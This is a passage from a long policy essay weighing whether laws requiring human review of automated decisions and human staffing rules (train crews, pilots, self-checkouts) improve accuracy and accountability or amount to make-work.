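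Robodebt would have failed Huq's test. Huq separates predictions from findings about what someone did, and notes that statistical evidence is a poor basis for blame because it would look the same if the facts were different. The student's average, for example, was A$1,000 a fortnight whichever months he had worked. A trial run against real payslips would have exposed the problem. But a department that ignored its lawyers and a tribunal might have ignored an auditor too, so the right Huq proposes would need a court willing to stop a whole system and someone able to bring the case.

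The deepest disagreement is about people whose cases a good system gets wrong. Huq holds that an error alone is not a legal or moral wrong, and that what matters is whether the system was flawed. A defender of human decisions would say that Catherine Taylor deserved a hearing even from an agency whose software was right 99 times in 100.

Adam-Prassl (2026) also criticizes the right, but he does not share Huq's faith in better machines. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he considers the aims behind Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". He would involve people before, after and above the loop. Workers could, for example, negotiate over a scoring system before their employer starts using it, which might protect more people than an appeal after a dismissal.

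### What would defeat each argument

The argument from unforeseen cases fails if software comes to handle such cases better than the available officials do. Whether it does is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between a housing office and a hospital. Much of the argument from reasons would fail too, once software could explain a refusal truthfully and respond to a good objection. That would leave the claim that only a person can decide for the right reason.

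Greater accuracy weakens the argument from accountability less, because someone would still have to answer for the remaining errors. A liability law that made deployers pay promptly for errors would address most of this concern without a human reviewer. It would not satisfy Meliniotis, who holds that responsible judgment is part of what makes a ruling legitimate.

The arguments from dignity and role-reversibility would hold even if software made no mistakes. A critic of the dignity argument would have to show that software can be a moral agent, or that human officials with heavy caseloads don't bear the moral weight of their decisions either. The role-reversibility argument would fail if equal citizenship didn't depend on who judges. Both arguments also require accepting more errors when software is more accurate than people. If software wrongly imprisoned one defendant in 100 and judges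 wrongly imprisoned three, anyone who insisted on judges would have to accept two more wrongful imprisonments per 100 defendants for the sake of dignity or equality.

The arguments also favour different kinds of law. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a person, a right to opt out in advance, and a complete exclusion of machines from certain decisions. Catherine Taylor considers a right to contest sufficient. The role-reversibility argument favours exclusion, because a defendant who is happy with a robot judge can't waive other citizens' interest in who judges. All three will be harder to apply as people and software increasingly make decisions together.

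Defenders usually limit the arguments that don't depend on accuracy to grave matters such as prison and medical care, where the drawbacks of a human decision are easiest to justify. But most human review rules concern jobs, loans, insurance and benefits. In those areas, the case for a human depends mainly on whether reviewers actually notice errors, give reasons and answer for the result.

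## The case that human review promises more than it delivers

Most human review rules assume that a reviewer can tell when the machine is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they rarely cited evidence for this assumption. Green shares many of the concerns behind these rules, but he thinks that reviewers mostly can't do what the rules require and that the rules make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

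### Three kinds of policy and two flaws

Of the 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that score risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. For example, the developer of a widely used bail tool stresses that judges don't have to follow it. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

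Green thinks all three kinds of policy fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions leave out most of the controversial cases, because a person usually already makes the final decision when someone's liberty or children are at stake. Discretion helps only if officials overrule the machine in the right cases, and he reads the research as showing that they usually don't. The policies that require meaningful involvement don't define it precisely, but they generally expect reviewers to be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant evidence. Green argues that being able to override the system and understanding it do little to improve decisions, and that weighing all the relevant evidence is very hard.

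Green explains this partly with an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then tells the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the information the software used, and much weaker when she can find out something new, such as that the criminal record in the file belongs to somebody else. Green himself cites an evaluation that found child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

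Second, Green concludes that the promise of human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court worried that COMPAS scores might be inaccurate or biased, but allowed them because judges kept their discretion. Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway.

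Promising human review also shifts blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put such a system into use.

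### Quasi-automation

A company can use a nominal reviewer to escape a law on solely automated decisions. Suppose a lender's software refuses 500 applicants a day. Even where Article 22 allows automated refusals, each applicant can ask a person to reconsider. But if the lender hires a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal, and the clerk counts as taking part in the decision, the article no longer applies and the applicants lose that right.

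The researcher Ben Wagner called this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation" in a 2019 article, *Liable, but Not in Control?* The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) for decisions that people formally make but that a system's recommendations have shaped. If an official accepts a recommendation mainly because it came from the system, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one.

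From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. An adviser formally decided every case and could change the category, but advisers had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

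European regulators say that token involvement doesn't count, and the *SCHUFA* ruling makes the lender's trick riskier, but it is hard to prove that involvement is token. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a warning sign. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers were deferring to the system or that it was usually right. Requiring more overrides would be a poor solution, because some of them would replace correct results with wrong ones. The EDPS instead suggests that when staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the process is automated and add safeguards accordingly.

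Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims that make companies' products look greener than they are. They also identify a legal incentive to use the phrase. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a firm could have gained by saying its system had a human in the loop without saying what the human did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

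### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the person nearest the controls can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They didn't recognise that the plane had stalled, and they never regained control.

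The pilots made serious mistakes, but investigators found that they had not been adequately trained to fly in those conditions without automation. Elish, as quoted by the EDPS, says that jumping into an emergency at the last minute "is something humans do not do well". The airline and the manufacturer could have prepared for such a handover years earlier. Calling the crash "pilot error" puts nearly all the responsibility on the pilots, who had only minutes to respond.

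The same thing can happen with self-driving cars. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her, because its designers hadn't programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and bore the criminal and civil liability. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job in which she had nothing to do for 19 minutes and then had to react almost instantly.

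Chiodo and colleagues want courts to divide liability instead of placing it all on the operator. Their model is a group of British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. The same approach could work when a program and a reviewer exchange information many times before reaching a decision. Such exchanges reveal more about how the system reached its result, but they also make it harder to tell whose contribution caused an error.

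### What the person is supposed to do

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each do better, to help designers plan air traffic control. Machines were better at repetitive work and humans at improvising. Crootof and colleagues call dividing work this way the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lists are partly accurate, but legislators fall into the trap when they assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can also create new weaknesses. For instance, a caseworker who used to interview claimants may be good at spotting a dishonest answer but bad at watching a screen all day for a wrong score.

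The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of their examples. The plant had people on duty to deal with the unexpected, but its instruments misled them about what was happening. One instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff took actions that uncovered the core, which looks like simple human error without that context.

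Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to state what the person is for. They list nine roles, and one person may fill several:

- Corrective: fixing errors, countering bias, or adapting a result to an unusual case.
- Resilience: taking over or shutting the system down when it fails.
- Justificatory: giving reasons for the decision.
- Dignitary: showing respect for the person it affects.
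- Accountability: answering for the result, fairly or as a scapegoat.
- Stand-in: demonstrating that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
- Friction: slowing the process down.
- "Warm body": keeping a person in work.
- Interface: helping people use the system.

Each role requires something different. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions must understand them but may not need the power to change them, and one who is there to take the blame only needs to be present. Legislators who don't choose a role can't tell whether the reviewer is succeeding. The list of roles also limits Green's argument, because his evidence is mainly about correcting errors. A judge who is no more accurate than software could still give a defendant reasons and take responsibility for the sentence, unless she signs without thinking.

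Poor review may be better than none, even for correcting errors. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human reviewed them, compared with 44% when one did. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so review may not explain all of the difference. More reviewers also won't solve the problem at an agency where 44% of reviewed accusations are wrong.

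### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight to replace the general assumption that human oversight works. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in a public report before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on whether it is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on software. Wisconsin's courts would probably have had to give up COMPAS under this test, because sentencing needs discretion and the developer kept the weights secret.

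If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must show beforehand that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first with laypeople in a lab, then with the officials who will use it, and monitoring those officials after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed it in public and approved it.

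This plan puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system, which can best afford the tests. It also has drawbacks. Existing staff keep making mistakes while the agency runs experiments, and an elected council may approve a bad system because it is popular or cheap. Officials may also be more careful in a laboratory than on a busy day at work. And the plan covers only government. Private employers don't answer to a council, so a legislature would need to give a regulator the job of approving their systems.

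The EDPS also favours public review before deployment, but gives more attention to the reviewer's job. Drawing on earlier research, it sets four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the means to intervene, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Most statutes omit the last condition. It matters when an insurer sets targets for staff to keep close to an algorithm's predictions, because a well-informed reviewer with full authority may still put the company's savings first.

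The EDPS adds practical measures, including enough time, decent working conditions, regular outside audits and training on examples of the system's failures. It also describes a method used in airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and shows the screener whether she caught them. A benefits agency could plant errors in the same way to measure directly whether its reviewers notice mistakes. Few human review rules require such a measurement.

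### When liability makes reviewers defer

Making reviewers liable for carelessness can encourage them to defer to the program, even though liability seems an obvious way to stop rubber-stamping. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a program's advice is wrong. If she follows bad advice, she shares the blame with the hospital and the developer and pays $10,000. If she overrules good advice, she bears the blame alone and pays $100,000. Following the program costs her $6,000 on average and overruling it costs $40,000, so she follows advice she believes is probably wrong. She would have to be about 91% sure the advice was wrong before overruling it became cheaper.

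Malpractice law could produce this imbalance. Crootof and colleagues describe a prediction by three other scholars that once medical software performs well enough, following it will become the standard of care. Doctors would then be liable for any harm that results from departing from it, so they would defer to it more often and their own skills would fade. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues thought this was still some way off, because the law was less favorable to doctors who deferred to software.

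Equal penalties for both kinds of mistake would remove the doctor's reason to defer, but might leave nobody willing to do the job. A reviewer who decides 5,000 cases a year and gets 1% wrong would make 50 mistakes and, at $10,000 each, owe $500,000. She would refuse the job unless her employer covered the penalties, and then they would no longer deter her.

Putting the liability on the company makes more sense. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can see whether a firm has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether she could really overrule the system. A provider could make its claim that she can credible by promising to pay if oversight fails. When failures are hard to prove, the promised payment has to exceed the loss. If a failure costs a client €100,000 and the client can prove it only half the time, the provider must promise €200,000 for the client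 to break even on average.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, finds that contractual promises about human oversight are weak. American courts generally won't enforce a contractual penalty that exceeds compensation for the loss. English courts may allow a larger penalty to protect a legitimate interest, but he knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human oversight as such an interest. Insurers also began excluding generative AI from some cover in January 2026, which reduces what providers can credibly promise. A contract between a hospital and its software supplier also doesn't by itself compensate the patient.

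### Whether better design would solve the problem

Defenders of human review can reply that badly designed jobs cause these failures. Nobody should expect much from a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim or an adviser whose manager prohibits overrides. American railway regulation supports this reply. Crootof and colleagues describe federal rules for systems that stop trains automatically to prevent accidents. Designers must give the operator adequate warning before she has to act, tell her promptly what the system is doing and why, and keep her actively involved so she doesn't rely on it too much. Companies must also record their assumptions about how people will perform and be able to check those assumptions later. An expert agency enforces these detailed rules because failures kill people, but few legislatures would pay for similar supervision of loan refusals.

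Colorado's and California's new rules are a more realistic test. When an employer argues that a score didn't influence its decision, Colorado considers whether the reviewer had authority and time and looked independently at other evidence. California requires employers to corroborate some dismissals. Authority adds the least, since the judges in Green's examples and the advisers in Poland's job centres already formally had it. Time matters more because it prevents the fastest rubber-stamping, but a reviewer can spend ten minutes reading a file and still defer to the score.

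Independent evidence is the strongest requirement because it lets a supervisor check a fact, such as whether a warehouse worker's scanner was broken, instead of guessing whether an algorithm is right. Green himself considers it promising to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. A supervisor who sees the score first may look only for evidence that supports it.

Human review may get worse over time, even when the reviewer's job is well designed. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether staff can still catch failures after using a system for a long time.

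Better design also doesn't answer Green's objection to systems that agencies shouldn't use at all. A careful detective might have prevented the wrongful arrest in Detroit, but the police would still have been using a system that was nearly always wrong. For systems that are worth using, the main obstacle to careful review is cost. Independent inquiries into the 300 Baltimore dismissals, at three hours each, would have taken 900 hours, about half a year's work for one person. The same inquiry into each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 900,000 hours, and an insurer would either stop refusing small claims or look for reviewers who sign off quickly.

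## The case that the rules are make-work

If careful review is expensive and quick review achieves little, a law that requires either needs another explanation. An old one from economics is that the people who do the required work gain wages, everyone else pays slightly more, and legislators can publicly justify the rule on safety grounds. On this view, many human review and staffing rules are make-work, meaning that the labour they require is worth less than it costs.

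Suppose a law requires a supermarket to staff one more checkout for 16 hours a day. At $20 an hour, this costs $320 a day, or about $117,000 a year. If 1,500 customers shop there daily and the store passes on the whole cost, each pays about 21 cents more per visit. The cashiers have a good reason to lobby their senator, but hardly any customer will do so over 21 cents. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Bruce Yandle added the role of public reasons in a 1983 article that compared regulation to bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers welcomed them because the bans closed their competitors.

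Olson's account assumes that most voters aren't paying attention. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks many of them agree with the cashiers. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he describes a "make-work bias", a tendency to underestimate how much society gains by saving labour. He relied partly on a 1996 survey that asked economists and the American public why the economy wasn't doing better. The public was much more likely than the economists to blame technology for displacing workers. If Caplan is right, staffing rules could be popular even without a lobby. But his evidence concerns the economy as a whole, and a woman who wants a person to hear her benefits appeal may have no view on whether labour-saving machines make the country richer.

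Crootof and colleagues use the term "warm body" for a role that exists simply to keep a person in work, and a legislature may openly create such a role. The make-work charge is most serious when a law has this purpose but its supporters defend it on safety grounds, because then nobody asks whether the law is a sensible way to help the workers.

### Lobel's comparison

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that legislators judge machines by their failures alone and don't ask how often people fail at the same task. She would compare the two on six points: performance (including accuracy and safety), the number of people each can serve, how well each one's decisions can be explained, how easily others can detect its failures, its prospects for improvement, and who is liable. Where the machine does better, she thinks the law should sometimes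 require its use and even prohibit people from intervening. One of her examples is clearing old criminal records. Many people entitled to a clean record never apply for one, and software could clear their records without an application.

Lobel also wants legislators to judge whether a machine is safe and ready without considering the jobs it would eliminate. She treats what society owes the workers it replaces as a separate question, which she would answer with retraining, taxes and social welfare.

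Her method suits tasks with an agreed goal, such as avoiding crashes. It is harder to apply to a dismissal, where the employer and the worker may disagree about what the correct decision is. The six points also leave out most of what defenders of human decisions care about, although *The Case for Automation Rights*, a shorter essay by Lobel, adds the protection of rights and liberties. Staffing rules add a person to a machine that is already there, so the useful comparison is how safe the machine is with and without that person.

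### Firemen on diesel engines

The standard example of make-work is the locomotive fireman, who tended the fire on a steam engine. Diesel engines have no fire to tend, but in 1937 American railway unions won an agreement that kept firemen on most diesels. The unions argued that a second person could watch the track and take over if the engineer fell ill. Railroads called the arrangement "featherbedding", a term for paying people whose work isn't needed.

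In 1962 a presidential commission sided largely with the railroads and found that most freight and yard diesels could run safely without a fireman. Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators let the railroads phase out up to 90% of those jobs. Long-serving firemen could stay until they retired, while others got severance pay or other jobs.

Contracts had protected most of these jobs, but some states also had "full-crew" laws. California's voters repealed theirs by ballot initiative in 1964, so voters don't always follow Caplan's make-work bias when they consider a particular rule. Arkansas kept its laws, and in 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld them, ruling that the legislature, rather than a court, should weigh their cost against a disputed gain in safety.

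The unions' argument for firemen had some merit, since engineers do fall ill. It failed because the benefit seemed too small to justify paying a full-time wage on every train. Unions now make much the same argument for conductors.

### Two people on a freight train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Today an engineer drives, and a conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railroads want to run trains with the engineer alone. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule requiring two-person crews by default. Smaller railroads may continue established one-person operations, and may start new ones without hazardous cargo, if they notify the agency and take certain precautions. The largest railroads need the agency's approval, and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer".

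Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the FRA relied on evidence that some trains are now nearly three miles long, that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, and that conductors perform eight safety functions that automatic train control doesn't. The agency also had testimony from crews, including a former engineer who described a small child on the track not responding to the horn or bell. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine to warn the child, and the engineer credited the conductor with saving the child's life.

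None of this compares the accident rates of one-person and two-person crews. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the agency had not identified a single accident caused by having one person instead of two, and had not linked human error or longer trains to crew size. In 2019 the FRA had dropped an earlier version of the rule because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. Five years later it reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same research. The majority answered that an agency may act before there are enough accidents to provide statistics, and that the railroads had no evidence that crew size makes no difference. That is a reasonable standard for agency action under uncertainty, but it leaves open whether the rule saves lives.

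The accident that started the debate is also inconclusive. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night and left before it rolled into the town. Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that another crew member would have prevented the disaster.

Rinehart points out that European countries have moved to one-person freight crews. This evidence is relevant, but European freight trains are usually less than half a mile long, so walking back to a faulty car takes far less time.

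The FRA estimated that its rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, counting equipment, applications and reports but not conductors' wages. It left out wages because the largest railroads already use two people and can apply to use one. Branch thought it absurd to require more labour without counting its cost, since a railroad that fails to get approval must keep paying someone it would otherwise do without. The majority replied that the railroads' claims about large labour costs had no factual basis.

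The estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rule protects jobs. At $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, $6.6 million would employ fewer than ten conductors for the decade. A rule that saved thousands of jobs would cost far more.

Even a much higher cost could be justified. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing the 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic would be worth about $610 million. If a conductor costs $500 a trip, the rule would break even by preventing one disaster on that scale in every 1.2 million trips, before counting smaller accidents. No one has the data to say whether conductors achieve this. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2016 that accident reports record how many people were in the controlling cab, which would help answer the question.

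The rule has unusual political support. The Biden administration wrote it, and the Trump administration defended it in court, for which BLET, a union of engineers and trainmen, gave the Trump administration "full credit". *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from the NTU, a taxpayers' group that had filed a brief supporting the railroads, calls safety a "guise". In September 2025, a Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal the rule, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025).

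The approval process will show whether the FRA is serious about safety or mainly wants to preserve jobs. The railroads told the court that approval would be "virtually impossible" to obtain. PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules, reports that Georgia Central Railway has since applied to run one-person trains on two routes. If the agency refuses well-supported applications, or takes years to decide them, the case that the rule is make-work becomes much stronger.

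Exemptions of this kind can be delayed. According to comments to the White House from ICLE, a law-and-economics research group, General Motors applied in January 2018 for exemptions for a self-driving car, the road safety agency took 15 months to ask for public comment, and GM withdrew in 2020 without a decision. ICLE proposes performance standards in place of rules that assume a human operator. A car would have to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, for example, but wouldn't need a brake pedal. The FRA's test for large railroads is close to such a standard, with the burden of proof on the railroad.

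### Pilots and truck drivers

Airline pilots' unions have made the safety argument at least twice. The evidence supported them once, but not when they argued for a third crew member in the cockpit. Many American airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and the Air Line Pilots Association wanted a third crew member on the next generation of jets too. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that safety did not require one. Airlines have flown those jets with two pilots since, and flying has become much safer.

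American and European rules still require two pilots on large airliners. Some in the industry hoped to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of this arrangement and concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, it could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot may fall ill or doze off, has to use the toilet, and has no one to catch her mistakes. A resting colleague woken for an emergency also needs time to become alert. The pilots' unions had jobs to protect when they opposed the idea, but they appear to have been right about current aircraft, though better cockpits could change that.

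Aviation also shows that the law can require both a person and a machine. Lobel explains that airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the pilots, who stay on board, hand control to the autopilot.

Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill requiring human safety operators in self-driving trucks in 2023, and a nearly identical one in September 2024. Supporters said the first bill would protect both road safety and the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers. Lobel wants to treat safety and jobs as separate questions. She approves of the 2023 veto, citing evidence that self-driving trucks are safer and that letting a trucker override them could make them less safe.

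The safety case for permanently requiring a driver is weak. A person with nothing to do for hours is poorly prepared to take control of a truck within seconds, as Uber's test-car crash in Arizona showed. The rule would also be so expensive that it comes close to a ban, because the haulier would pay for the self-driving equipment and still pay a driver for every hour on the road. Requiring a driver during testing is easier to defend, since developers use safety drivers then anyway.

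As evidence for the trucks, Lobel cites a federal figure that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. But the agency that published the figure cautioned against treating human error as the cause of those crashes, and the figure doesn't include the new mistakes that software would make.

### Rhode Island's checkouts

Rhode Island passed the first statewide staffing rule for self-checkouts in June 2026. From 1 January 2027, grocery stores must staff at least one checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). PaymentsJournal's *Rhode Island’s Self-Checkout Law Could Become a National Model* adds that employees who monitor self-checkouts cannot be given other duties, and that fines are tied to a full shift's wages.

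Each successive bill required fewer staffed lanes per self-checkout. My Backyard News' *RI Legislation* reports that the 2024 bill required one staffed lane per self-checkout, and My Backyard News' *RI* reports that the 2025 bill required one for every two. Both bills would have limited stores to six self-checkouts. A store with six would have needed six cashiers under the first bill and three under the second, but needs two under the law that passed. This looks more like a bargain between a union and grocers than a calculation of how many cashiers shoppers need.

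Grocery Dive reports that the sponsors said they were concerned that self-checkouts overtax workers and frustrate shoppers, particularly older ones. The law would help shoppers who can't manage the screen, but one staffed lane that is always open would provide most of that benefit. In *The UFCW ‘Celebrates Passage Of First Statewide Self-Checkout Legislation In Rhode Island’* (2026), the grocery workers' union also predicted that the law would help the state recover millions in tax revenue, and pointed to retail theft. But Rhode Island doesn't tax most groceries, and a store would already save money by hiring a cashier who prevents more theft than she costs.

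This rule fits the make-work description best of the current staffing rules discussed here. It still costs little, perhaps 20 cents a visit where the store has to add a cashier and nothing where it already has enough. Shoppers who like talking to a cashier may think that is worth paying.

### Who asks for the rules

Governor Dan McKee signed the checkout bill at a ceremony in the union's offices, according to UFCW (2026). Unions and professional groups have also backed several human review rules. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, the state's law on dismissal by software. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the law that has clinicians decide whether insured care is medically necessary. More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 comments on the train crew rule supported it, probably because its supporters were well organised, since few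 people without a connection to the railways write to the FRA.

When a rule's sponsors stand to gain from it, their claims are worth checking, but they may still be true. Pilots gain from a two-pilot rule, and so do passengers if the second pilot prevents crashes. Opponents have interests too, so legislators who dismissed every self-interested argument would have to ignore both sides. Railroads would save conductors' wages, while people who live beside the track would bear part of any added risk.

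A more useful test is who would do the required work. Under the checkout law, cashiers would do it, and the union represents them. Under SB 947, managers would review dismissals, and managers generally don't belong to the union. The federation's members benefit because software can't dismiss them unchecked, so the federation's interest largely matches the law's stated purpose. The doctors' case is mixed because a rule that puts clinicians in charge creates work for the profession, but doctors also see their patients go without care when an insurer refuses to pay.

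Khan finds that unions often support these bills but propose few of them. Other bills go further and would prohibit employers from replacing certain workers with AI, including teachers, court reporters and nurses. These bills resemble staffing rules more than human review rules, and an argument for letting a dismissed worker see a manager doesn't justify them.

### Labour's reply

Unions can agree that a rule protects jobs but deny that this is a flaw. Khan describes how software can replace a worker's judgment, which erodes her skills and authority and eventually lowers her pay. A nurse who must follow a program's advice gets less practice at assessing patients. The hospital may then hire someone with less training to do the same job, and she can no longer bargain by threatening to leave, because the hospital doesn't need her knowledge. A right to override the program helps her keep her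 skill and bargaining power.

Some of this also benefits the public. When the program fails, patients need a nurse who can work without it, and a hospital trying to save money this year may not pay to keep her in practice. Frontline workers also notice things missing from the data. These arguments are about the quality of care, and researchers can test them like any other safety claim.

Bargaining power is different because it mostly moves money from owners and customers to workers. Someone who thinks workers get too small a share may consider that good in itself. Most economists would answer that the law can move the money more cheaply. Suppose a conductor costs $80,000 a year and adds $20,000 worth of safety. Without the rule, he would take another job at $55,000. The public could pay him the missing $25,000 every year and still be $35,000 better off, even after losing the safety benefit,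 while he would be no poorer. The payments would end when he retired, but a staffing rule requires the railroad to replace him. The 1963 arbitration award for firemen worked partly on this principle.

This answer depends on somebody paying. Compensation needs a separate law and a budget, and a legislature that repeals a staffing rule doesn't have to pass either. The main American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade never covered automation, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. So conductors may reasonably prefer the rule they have to a payment that economists say they could get. Money also doesn't restore a nurse's authority over a patient's care. These are reasons to negotiate protections and payments before a job disappears, but they don't show that the job is worth keeping forever.

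Some unions already secure human review in their contracts, as Khan notes. Bargaining for it has the advantage that workers must decide what they would give up in return, such as part of a pay rise. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most can get this protection only from a law.

In 2019 the Oregon branch of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, proposed a ballot measure limiting grocery stores to two self-checkouts each. According to SHRM's *Rhode Island’s New Self-Checkout Law Signals Growing Trend*, the measure was meant to stop stores from relying on self-checkout instead of employees. When supporters state this aim openly, voters can at least compare the proposal with other ways of helping cashiers.

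### What ten minutes of review must achieve

Whether a human review rule is make-work can depend on fairly small sums. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, each review costs $6.67 of her time. The rule is make-work only if the corrections she makes, plus the value people place on a human hearing, are worth less than that per case on average.

The necessary success rate depends on the stakes. If correcting an error is worth $50, she must correct one in every 7.5 cases to cover her cost. At $500 the rate is one in 75, and for a wrongful dismissal that costs a worker $10,000, it is one in 1,500. These rates are net of any errors she introduces. If a reviewer corrects three wrong decisions in 100 cases but wrongly changes two correct ones, the net gain is one correct decision, assuming the errors are equally serious. At $500 an error, her work is then worth $5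 a case, so the hearing must be worth at least another $1.67 to cover her cost.

The value of the hearing is harder to measure. An applicant who is refused a loan may want a person to listen to her even if the answer stays the same. If that is worth $10 to her, the review is worthwhile even if it never corrects an error. But she benefits only if someone actually considers her case. At $40 an hour, a reviewer who approves a refusal in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors did on average, would cost just over a cent, but even that would be wasted if the reviewer corrected no errors and listened to no one.

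Reviewing decisions only on request lowers the cost to about 33 cents per decision if 5% of people ask, and the people who ask are likely to value a hearing most. Highly paid reviewers raise the cost. Ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $25 at $150 an hour, so a rule that lets a trained nurse handle simple cases may be worth its cost even if a rule that requires a doctor is not.

The sum omits some effects. Review can delay a payment that somebody needs urgently. It can also make a company more careful, because managers who know that a person will check their software's decisions may fix the software beforehand. This second effect may be large, and it wouldn't appear in any count of reversed decisions.

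Economists also object that if people value a human hearing at more than $6.67, a company could offer one and charge for it, so no law is needed. This objection has some force for a bank choosing how to treat its existing customers. It has much less for a person whose score comes from a credit agency she never chose, or for an applicant who can't tell whether anyone will read her file. The Baltimore warehouse worker couldn't have paid for a careful review of his dismissal, because his employer didn't offer one.

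## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Unless people value the hearing itself, ten minutes of review is worth paying for only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. That depends on three rates. Call the machine's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that she catches *c*, and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns *f*. Review makes decisions more accurate only if

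*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

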